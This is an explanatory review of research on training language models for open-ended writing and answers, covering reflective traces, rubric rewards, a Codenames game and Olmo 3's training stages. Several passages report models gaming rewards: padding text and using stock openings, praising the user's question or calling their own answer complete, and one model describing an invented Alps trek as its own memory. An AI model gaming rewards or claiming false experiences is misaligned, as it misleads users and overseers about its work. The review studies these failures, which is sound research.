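Because $R_p$ is an average, seven sound reflections score no higher than one, and each additional reflection risks lowering the score. This probably helps explain why traces were about 20% shorter with the process reward than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's measure of reflection quality rose from 0.660 to 0.805. This measure uses the same criteria as the reward, so the rise shows that the model learned to meet those criteria, but it isn't independent evidence of better writing.

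The reward also depends on the judge recognizing bad reflections. In the shopping-centre example, later reflections raise the celebrities' fees by 20,000 yuan and the digital budget by 10,000. The total budget is fixed, but the printed revisions show no offsetting cuts. The score for budget allocation still rises from 5 to 10 out of 10.

### Where the twelve points came from

The table gives WritingBench scores for Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training. The starting model had already been through Qwen's own post-training.

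| Additional training | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| SFT on R²-Write's final answers, without traces | 76.70 |
| RL alone | 78.42 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 78.82 |
| Distillation, then RL | 80.22 |
| SFT on reflective traces | 80.71 |
| SFT on reflective traces, then RL | 82.22 |
| SFT on reflective traces, then RL with the process reward | 83.80 |

Plain distillation followed by reinforcement learning, without reflective traces, accounts for 8.4 points of the 12-point gain. Reflective traces add another 2.0 points, and the process reward adds 1.6.

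The gains from supervised training and reinforcement learning overlap a good deal. Reinforcement learning adds 6.6 points to the starting model's score but only 1.5 after supervised training on reflective traces. The form of its reward matters more than the reflections do. When the judge graded each answer on its own instead of comparing it with a reference, PPO alone scored 73.42, a loss of 5.0 points.

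Removing the traces from the supervised examples lowered the score by 4.0 points, but in Ren and colleagues' experiment, removing mathematics traces improved answers to chat prompts. Traces may help open-ended answers when they come from the same kind of task, although the two experiments also used different starting models and graders.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from reflection itself. The run without traces removed the plan and first draft as well as the reflections. Plain distillation kept a trace but used answers that hadn't gone through the revision loop. A cleaner control would keep the original plan and the revised answer and delete only the reflections. Without that control, reflective SFT's 1.9-point lead over distillation could come from the reflections, the better answers or both.

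The reflections also corrected errors less often than the comparison with mathematics would suggest. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1 classify the reflections that improved an answer. On WritingBench, 70% made general improvements, such as adding detail or clarifying the language, and 30% corrected an error or met a missed requirement. For research reports, where the model had source material to check against, 59% corrected an error or met a missed requirement.

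The training reduced math performance only slightly. Qwen3-8B scored 64.8 on AIME 2025 after the full procedure, compared with 65.5 after distillation and ordinary reinforcement learning, and 67.3 for the starting model in the pilot study.

### Claude on both sides of the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and judged the drafts in the data loop. DeepSeek-V3.1 then used those checklists to assign rewards, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded most of the final tests. The paper is inconsistent about which model graded WritingBench. According to one appendix, it was the benchmark's own grader, which Wu and colleagues fine-tuned from a Qwen model, but the list of costs includes WritingBench among the tests that Claude 3.7 graded.

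The scores suggest that R²-Write used Claude as its WritingBench grader. LongWriter-Zero scored 8.69 out of 10 with the Qwen-based grader but 76.56 out of 100 in the R²-Write results. Wang and colleagues, who say they used Claude 3.7, report similarly low scores, with LongWriter-8B, an earlier writing model, averaging 53 out of 100, compared with 7.91 out of 10 from the original grader. WritingBench scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

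If Claude graded the WritingBench answers, the same model family selected the revisions in the training data and scored the results. Plain distillation didn't include this selection, so part of R²-Write's lead over it could reflect Claude's preferences. This objection applies less to the gain from the process reward, because the run without that reward started from the same reflective examples and used the same checklists.

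Three human experts reviewed the checklist grading on 100 cases and agreed with about 90% of the judges' evaluations. But they were reviewing scores and reasons the judges had already given, which makes agreement easier. The paper reports no comparison in which people chose between the finished texts.

### Working backwards from a finished text

Wang and colleagues, whose requests R²-Write reuses, had taken a different approach to making traces. They started with a good text and searched for a plan that could have led to it. For a request $x$ and a finished text $y$, they looked for the trace $z$ that minimizes the text's perplexity:

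$$z^*=\arg\min_z \text{PPL}(y\mid x,z), \qquad \text{PPL}(y\mid x,z)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the tokens of a story a typical probability of 5%, the perplexity is 20. If putting a plan before the story raises that probability to 8%, the perplexity falls to 12.5, and the plan counts as a better explanation of the story.

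The search begins with a rough plan by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The same model then rewrites the plan one segment at a time while seeing the finished text, and the search keeps the version that gives that text the lowest perplexity. Copying the text into the plan would also lower perplexity, so the instructions tell the model not to copy. They also ask for phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait". Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 of the resulting plans with their texts, plus 17,000 examples mainly from mathematics, programming and science, to produce DeepWriter-8B.

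The model averaged 71.8 across WritingBench's six areas. Without the writing examples, the average fell to 62.7, but this removed the good texts as well as the traces. A more informative comparison kept the texts and replaced the refined traces with the rough first plans, which gave 68.0. The refined traces therefore added about 4 points, though they were also longer, so their content may not explain the whole gain. Leaving out the request for reflective phrases lowered the average to 69.3. More than half of that loss came from literature and arts, where the score fell from 70.57 to 62.04.

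In the R²-Write tests, DeepWriter scored 73.10, only 1.3 points above Qwen3-8B before its additional training. DeepWriter began from a base model, which may explain some of the gap between its score and the 80.71 that R²-Write reached after supervised training. Another difference that could matter is that R²-Write's traces include a draft in which a judge found faults, whereas DeepWriter's traces can include hesitation between ideas but lead to a text that was already finished.

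### Learning to plan from rewards alone

LongWriter-Zero tests whether useful reasoning traces for writing can develop without supervised examples. Wu and colleagues applied GRPO to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, using rewards for writing quality, appropriate length and correct format. They trained one version to think before answering and another to answer directly, and also fine-tuned the same base model on long texts. Their own test, Arena-Write, has 100 writing prompts and rates each model by comparing its answers with those of six other models.

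| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench | Arena-Write rating |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on long texts | 8.08 | 964 |
| RL without a trace | 8.04 | 668 |
| RL with a trace | 8.12 | 1221 |
| More pretraining, then RL with a trace | 8.69 | 1447 |

The first three models score almost the same on WritingBench but far apart on Arena-Write. The gains from thinking in the R²-Write pilot study could therefore be small partly because the grader misses differences. The Arena-Write comparison has weaknesses too, because its judge is Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which Wu and colleagues built their writing reward. The thinking version was also told to attend to style, audience and refinement, whereas the direct version was told only to produce the finished text.

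On Arena-Write, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning only when the model wrote a thinking trace. Without one, it scored almost 300 points lower than supervised fine-tuning. The thinking version's writing reward was close to zero in the early training steps, before it had learned the format, but later overtook that of the version that answered directly.

The final model was still trained on some supervised traces. Before its reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues pretrained it on another 30 billion tokens, mostly books, of which 1% were traces from their earlier thinking model. The model also learned some tricks for earning rewards. It sometimes used stock openings, inserted impressive-sounding words, or repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length.

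The traces grew during training and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues argue that once a plan is good enough, drafting whole paragraphs in the trace adds little and uses up space needed for the answer. R²-Write's supervised traces contain a complete draft, and its model scored higher than LongWriter-Zero in the Tongyi tests despite being a quarter of the size. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the higher score to the draft alone, but a model that only plans has no draft to check for continuity errors, such as a dead mother singing lullabies.

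## Rubric rewards for questions without a single right answer

R²-Write used checklists to select training examples and to judge reflections. For a rubric reward, a judge model applies a checklist to the answer itself and gives points for each criterion the answer meets. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues) argues that separate criteria help because they give partial credit. Sixteen incomplete answers to a medical question would all fail a pass-or-fail check and give GRPO no training signal, but a rubric can still rank them.

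### A checklist for each question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. For each question, the model received the question and a reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

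The simplest way to turn the judge's verdicts into a reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

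One of their published questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full requirement is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection is risky. The table applies five of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A shows the calculation but recommends 400 mEq, while Answer B recommends 150 mEq but leaves out the formula.

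| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **3.9** | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** |

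Answer A would give the patient more than twice the recommended dose, yet it earns the same reward as an answer that skips a formula. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, identify this as a general weakness of weighted sums. They instead use a model from educational testing, which estimates how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from weak ones, then infers an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts.

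Gunjal and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative called implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the answer and the full rubric, then gives one rating from 1 to 10. A sensible judge could then treat the wrong dose as decisive. This version did best overall. The hand-set categories seem to matter little, since removing their labels in a separate test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

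### How much the rubric added

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Implicit aggregation beat training on a judge's single overall rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, both in relative terms.

A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, helps explain where the advantage comes from.

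| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric raised the score by 7.8 points. A rubric written without the reference answer raised it by 8.1, and using both raised it by 12.0. A rubric therefore helps partly by giving the judge information about what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also provides. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the rating with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

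The benefit also depended on the judge. When the researchers repeated the medical training with four judge models, the rubric's lead over a plain rating ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points. The lead was largest with the smallest judge, perhaps because checking whether an answer mentions a dose is easier than rating its overall quality.

### Ten thousand rubrics for writing and empathy

It is harder to define criteria for a good story or a comforting reply than for a medical answer, which can be checked against a list of facts. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, using more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. Some rubrics covered a single prompt and others a whole type of task. The criteria in one rubric for a plain narrative style included short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion.

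They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which already wrote reasoning traces, on just over 5,000 examples. Training on all the tasks at once worked poorly. Training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered scores by about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, and training only on instruction following lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The researchers call this the "seesaw effect", and because of it they trained on instruction following first and added the creative tasks in a later stage.

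| Benchmark | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | Stories | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| WritingBench | Writing requests | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Judgemark v2 | Grading creative writing | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Collie | Writing under constraints | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| IFScale | Many instructions at once | 54.7 | 60.8 |
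| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| MATH-500 | Contest mathematics | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 63.8 | 59.4 |

The first seven scores rose by an average of 5.2 points. More than a third of the total gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades writing. The other six rose by an average of 3.9 points. Training against a judge's criteria could well teach a model to grade.

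Huang and colleagues describe general reasoning as preserved, and the average of the last five scores barely changed, from 73.8 to 73.4. However, the programming score fell by 4.3 points and the science score by 2.7. A gain on AIME 2024 offsets much of this in the average, but that gain is about one problem out of 30.

### How models game a rubric

In early runs, Huang's model quickly learned to raise its score without improving its answers, either by opening with praise for the user's question or by adding a note that described its own response as complete and well structured. The researchers examined responses with suspiciously high rewards, listed the tricks, and wrote a rubric to detect them. Any response that matched got a reward of zero. They report that this prevented collapses and allowed longer training, but they give no figures for the effect. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric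 Rewards* (2025) uses a gentler safeguard for research plans, a line in the prompt that tells the model not to praise its own solution.

A filter like this catches only tricks that someone has already noticed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked for less obvious ones in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, then had three stronger models regrade its answers. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured how many of them all three stronger models rejected.

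With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, or accepted statements that were only roughly on topic. In the bicarbonate example, a lenient judge might give an answer credit for the formula when it says only that the dose depends on body weight.

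These results bear on *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini both to train its models and to grade them. Some of the improvement was probably real, because when Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the model they had trained with a weak judge, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost only a quarter of the gain. The size of the rubrics' advantage over ratings is harder to trust. Gunjal's rating-based models also trained against GPT-4o-mini, but only the rubric-trained models practised on the kind of criteria that HealthBench uses.

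A stronger judge does not help if the rubric is incomplete. For the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b, Mahmoud's three graders preferred its answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can satisfy most of this rubric by saying more, and answers grew to between 1.6 and 4.1 times their original length across the four main runs.

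The comparison without a rubric also favored accuracy over length, because its instructions told graders to count false claims and to score a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Graders with different instructions might have scored the trained model higher. Even so, the drop in factual correctness is a serious fault in medical advice, however much a reader values brevity.

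Rubric training does not always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with expert-curated criteria for following complex instructions, and the model's responses became a third shorter as its rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make gaming harder by removing a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step and scoring all the responses to a prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward less reliably. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model without this change, its score from GPT-4o-mini on difficult HealthBench prompts climbed to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

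The decline was steeper on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600 without dropout and finished near 53% with it. Stopping at step 200 would have helped far more than dropout, since every version scored at least 67% then.

### Better answers, or more deliberation?

These scores don't show whether rubric training made a model think more carefully. Gunjal and colleagues don't report how long their models reasoned or how a matched model without reasoning performed. Some of their criteria reward reasoning in the visible answer, such as setting out the steps of the bicarbonate calculation, and a model could earn those points without checking or revising a draft. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is slight, indirect evidence that training improved more than presentation, because multiple-choice questions give no credit for an explanation.

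Huang and colleagues' model wrote traces, but so did the starting model. The paper gives no trace lengths and no comparison with thinking switched off. One of its examples suggests that training on a rubric can weaken a useful check. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model wrote in its trace that it is an AI without personal experiences, and repeated this in its answer. After training on the plain narrative rubric, the model's trace discusses what kind of story the user wants, and its answer describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps as its own memory. The printed trace is only an excerpt, so the full trace might note the problem later. But the rubric had criteria for voice, insight and style and none for truth, so it did not reward the original model's check.

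The trained answer also includes the line "My body was a symphony of ache", which is hardly plain narrative.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a model to write its own rubric while thinking, then answer. Training rewards the answer for meeting both this rubric and a reference rubric. The model scored 1.19 points higher on WildBench than a thinking model trained with an ordinary rubric reward, and its reasoning traces averaged 231 tokens, compared with 401 for ordinary thinking. Deciding what a good answer needs may therefore be more useful than thinking for longer. However, both models wrote traces, so this comparison doesn't show whether writing a trace is better than writing none.

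Reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks may also fail to preserve a reasoning trace. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, traces nearly disappeared under a reward that was not based on rubrics. A warm start only partly prevented this, and a penalty for short traces kept them longer.

Rubric training needs the matched comparison that Bhaskar and colleagues made with a reward model, but that control can fail because a model trained without a trace may begin to deliberate in its answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to three Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off. On contest mathematics, the models' answers grew longer and more accurate, and their internal activity moved toward that of thinking mode. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the shift was 56% of the original difference between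 the two modes. Researchers would therefore need to inspect the answers as well.

### A word game with a checkable score

Another way to train for open-ended work is to train on a different task, which avoids having to judge the open-ended work itself. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain target words and away from the others. They hoped that skill at finding distant associations would carry over to creative tasks.

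The model learned both to give clues and to guess. When it gave a clue, a fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash made the guesses. With $T$ as the set of target words, $N$ the non-target words and $G$ the guesses, the reward was

$$f(T,N,G)=\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}-\frac{|N\cap G|}{|N|}-\frac{|G\setminus(T\cup N)|}{|G|}$$

Suppose the targets are *chair*, *altar* and *stage*, the other words are *tide* and *salt*, and the clue is "platform". If the partner guesses *chair*, *stage* and *tide*, the reward is 2/3 − 1/2 − 0 ≈ 0.17. Guessing only the three targets earns 1. A program can calculate this reward without judging creativity, but a clue's score still depends on what Gemini associates with it.

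After 230 training steps, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, mostly by small amounts. Its score for 1,000-word stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100, and its accuracy at matching captions to New Yorker cartoons rose from 57.1% to 59.6%. The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models also improved slightly on both tests. In very short stories, however, the creativity score rose for the largest model, stayed level for the middle one, and fell for the smallest. The consistency of the largest model's gains suggests a real effect, but the researchers did not compare Codenames with any other training task, so training on word associations may not be the cause.

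Responses, including their reasoning, grew to 2.45 times their original length for the smallest model, 1.52 times for the middle one and 1.36 times for the largest. The smallest model's responses grew the most, but its creativity did not improve consistently. The training prompt told the models to reason, reflect and adjust before answering, so the game alone did not produce that structure.

Deshpande and colleagues compared thinking with non-thinking on one task, New York Times Connections, in which a player sorts 16 words into four themed groups. The table shows how many of the 652 puzzles the largest model solved completely.

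| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 50.8% | 47.2% |
| Thinking off | 27.3% | 27.3% |

Thinking almost doubled the share of puzzles solved. But training on a similar game made the thinking version worse and left the non-thinking version unchanged. The researchers attribute the decline to overthinking, since the trained model reasoned for longer and broke the one-group-per-word rule 17 times, up from 7. Those 10 extra violations explain only part of the decline, because the trained model solved about 23 fewer puzzles. The researchers did not compare the two versions on stories or humour, where the training had helped, so it is unknown whether those gains depended on the longer reasoning.

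## Olmo 3 Think: what each training stage did to mathematics and to chat

Most of the experiments so far changed one factor in a small model. DeepSeek-R1 went through a full post-training pipeline, but DeepSeek did not publish its training data. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each training stage, so outsiders can test the model before and after each one.

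The Olmo 3 family has three branches. Olmo 3 Think writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. In December, Ai2 added Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by continuing the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, according to its announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025).

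### How Ai2 trained the Think models

**Supervised fine-tuning** used about 2.25 million examples with reasoning traces, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B generated most of the traces for mathematics, code and exact instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 generated those for chat. A third of the examples came from one collection of mathematics problems, while the two main sources of ordinary chat prompts supplied less than 4%.

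Even a modest amount of chat data can greatly improve chat performance. In a trial on an older Ai2 model, training on 100,000 traces for mathematics, code and science gave an AlpacaEval score of 19.0. Adding up to 100,000 chat examples raised that score to 38.5 and left the mathematics score almost unchanged. Adding safety examples instead raised the AlpacaEval score to 33.0, so much of the gain probably came from training on general requests of any kind.

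**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** used 200,000 pairs of responses, all with traces. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the others. The researchers wanted a clear contrast in quality because imitation had stopped helping. Fine-tuning a 7B development model on the preferred responses alone lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so a pair can improve the model even if the preferred response is worse than those the model has already learned from.

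**Reinforcement learning** used about 105,000 prompts: 29% exact instructions, 29% mathematics, 22% code and 20% chat. Programs checked the responses in the first three groups. Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, scored each chat response between 0 and 1. Many chat prompts included a reference answer for comparison. The WildChat prompts, about 7% of the total, apparently did not, so only a small part of this stage rewarded strictly open-ended answers.

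### Mathematics kept rising while chat fell back

The table gives the scores Ettinger and colleagues report for the model after each training stage. IFBench tests whether the model can follow exact instructions of kinds that were not in its training. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Model and benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
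| 32B, LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| 32B, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| 32B, AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | – |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | – |
| 7B, IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | – |
| 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |

The model card Ai2's *Olmo-3-32B-Think-DPO* has the same 32B scores for the first three stages.

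Reinforcement learning doubled the 32B model's IFBench score and raised its AIME 2025 score by 7.4 points. During that stage, the model lost all 9.5 points that DPO had added on AlpacaEval 2. By contrast, R1's final stage of reinforcement learning raised chat scores far more than mathematics scores.

DPO raised the 32B model's AIME score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the first run of reinforcement learning. It also used far less energy than reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that generating responses for reinforcement learning took 87% of the energy that the 32B Think model's post-training used after the supervised stage.

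Reinforcement learning also lowered the chat scores of the Instruct models, which do not write traces. The 32B model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 69.7 to 59.8, while its AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9. The 7B model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 43.3 to 40.9.

### What could explain the fall

Noise is too small to explain the whole 9.5-point fall in AlpacaEval score. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that this score had an average standard deviation of 1.24 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, and the fall is more than five times that. However, Ai2 chose its DPO checkpoints after comparing benchmark scores from several settings. This favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, so some of the first drop, from 78.6 to 74.2, could come from an inflated starting score.

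A longer reasoning trace can't have lowered the score directly, because Ai2 removed the traces before judging. The length of the visible answer could have affected it, though. Larger models tend to write longer responses, so the DPO pairs may have taught the model to give fuller, more heavily formatted answers, which reinforcement learning then did little to reward. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for formatting, and the technical report doesn't give the length of the Think models' answers at each stage.

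Part of the AlpacaEval 2 gain from DPO may also come from Olmo adopting a style that the benchmark's judge rates highly. DPO trained Olmo to prefer Qwen3-32B's responses to a weaker model's, and Qwen3-32B scores well on the benchmark (75.6).

However, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also found a decline using a different judge. It tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4.1-mini to grade the open-ended answers. The Think model's scores peaked after DPO and fell after reinforcement learning on all four chat and writing tests. On the Alpaca instructions, its win rate against the base model dropped from 95.2% to 83.9%. AlpacaEval 2 had shown a slight rise for the same two checkpoints, so the size and even the direction of the change depend on the test.

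The mixture of rewards seems the most likely cause. Exact instructions are scored by a program that checks, for example, for a forbidden word, so clumsy prose can get full marks. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B model with reinforcement learning on exact instructions alone, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding the other kinds of prompts largely prevented the fall. In the RL-Zero branch, training on exact instructions raised the base model's IFEval score from 44.7% to 59.7%, but GPT-4.1-mini chose the trained model's answers on the Alpaca instructions only 32.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

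The 32B Think model did train on the full mixture, so the chat reward must have been too weak to maintain its score. Ai2's algorithm may have weakened the reward because it follows Dr. GRPO in not dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which gives prompts with widely spread rewards more influence. Suppose four responses to an exact instruction earn 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. If the judge gives four chat responses 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, their advantages are only −0.1 and +0.1. With the division, both sets would be −1 and +1. Ai2 doesn't state in the technical report how widely the judge's scores varied, so this is only a possibility. Training the 32B model again with a larger share of chat prompts would test the mixture more directly.

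### Each gain depends on the stages before it

Ai2 applied the training stages to its released models in one order, so the table can't show what each stage would have done on its own. An experiment on the 7B model gives a partial answer. Ai2 ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps from the supervised checkpoint and, separately, from the DPO checkpoint.

| Training of the 7B Think model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
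|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| SFT + DPO | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| SFT + RL | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| SFT + DPO + RL | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2025 score by 4.8 points when it came straight after supervised training, but by only 1.5 points after DPO. DPO alone raised the score by 5.1 points, but adding it before reinforcement learning raised the final score by only 1.8. The model learned overlapping skills in the two stages, and whichever stage came first appeared more important.

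In chat, reinforcement learning did not improve AlpacaEval scores from either starting point, and the model that had been through DPO kept its lead throughout. Nobody has tried reinforcement learning first and DPO afterwards, an order that might preserve more of the gain in chat.

DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the 7B model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the effect at issue in the pass@k dispute.

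### Taking the trace away

Karouzos and colleagues also tested the Think models with their reasoning suppressed, by inserting an empty trace at the start of each response so that the model went straight to its answer. Each cell below gives the score with the trace, then without it. WildBench scores run from −8 to 10. PRISM contains questions about values and contested topics, and WritingPrompts contains requests for stories. Scores for PRISM, WritingPrompts and Alpaca are win rates against the base model, while those for the news summaries are win rates against reference summaries.

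| 7B Think | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH algebra (% correct) | 76.4 / 56.4 | 74.6 / 47.4 | 76.8 / 48.6 |
| WildBench | 4.3 / 0.8 | 5.1 / 1.4 | 4.6 / 1.4 |
| Alpaca | 84.3 / 83.4 | 95.2 / 88.0 | 83.9 / 84.7 |
| PRISM | 92.5 / 88.6 | 95.7 / 92.0 | 93.7 / 88.6 |
| WritingPrompts | 96.8 / 92.5 | 98.0 / 95.4 | 97.3 / 93.3 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 97.2 / 55.6 | 91.6 / 44.7 | 97.8 / 49.6 |

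Removing the trace made WildBench answers and news summaries much worse but made little difference to stories. On WildBench, removing it lowered the score by 3.5 points after supervised training, 3.7 after DPO and 3.2 after reinforcement learning. The model already depended on its trace for WildBench and news summaries after supervised training on other models' reasoning, and reinforcement learning did not increase that dependence.

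Ai2 did not train the Think model on empty traces, so these gaps probably overstate what a trace adds. The 7B Instruct model, which Ai2 trained to answer directly, scores 6.1 on WildBench, higher than the Think model with its trace. But its supervised training included nearly four times as many WildChat prompts, and WildBench overlaps with WildChat. On the Alpaca instructions, the Think model does better, with a win rate of 83.9% compared with 66.3% for Instruct.

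### Where the variety of answers disappeared

The main purpose of the suppression test was to find out why post-trained models give such similar answers each time. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled $K = 16$ answers, removed any traces, and converted each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. Their main measure of diversity is

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

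$D$ is one minus the average similarity of the 120 possible pairs of answers, so it is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. Across 15 tasks, $D$ averaged 0.32 for the base model and 0.12 for the final Think model. The table shows how much each stage changed $D$, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
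| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all the loss of variety in the Think branch's answers came from supervised fine-tuning, though reinforcement learning is often blamed for repetitive answers. The researchers suspect this is because only two models wrote most of the training examples. The Instruct model started from a Think checkpoint, and its supervised stage, which used examples from more sources, restored some of the lost variety. However, no run changed only the number of models writing the examples, and the Instruct examples also differed in subject and had no reasoning traces.

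Some of the variety lost on mathematics problems was in wrong answers, but roughly 60% of the narrowing remained when the researchers compared only correct ones. In stories, where variety is valuable in itself, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16 was 6.9 for the base model and 2.6 for the final Think model, according to a related measure. GPT-4.1-mini still chose the Think model's stories 97% of the time.

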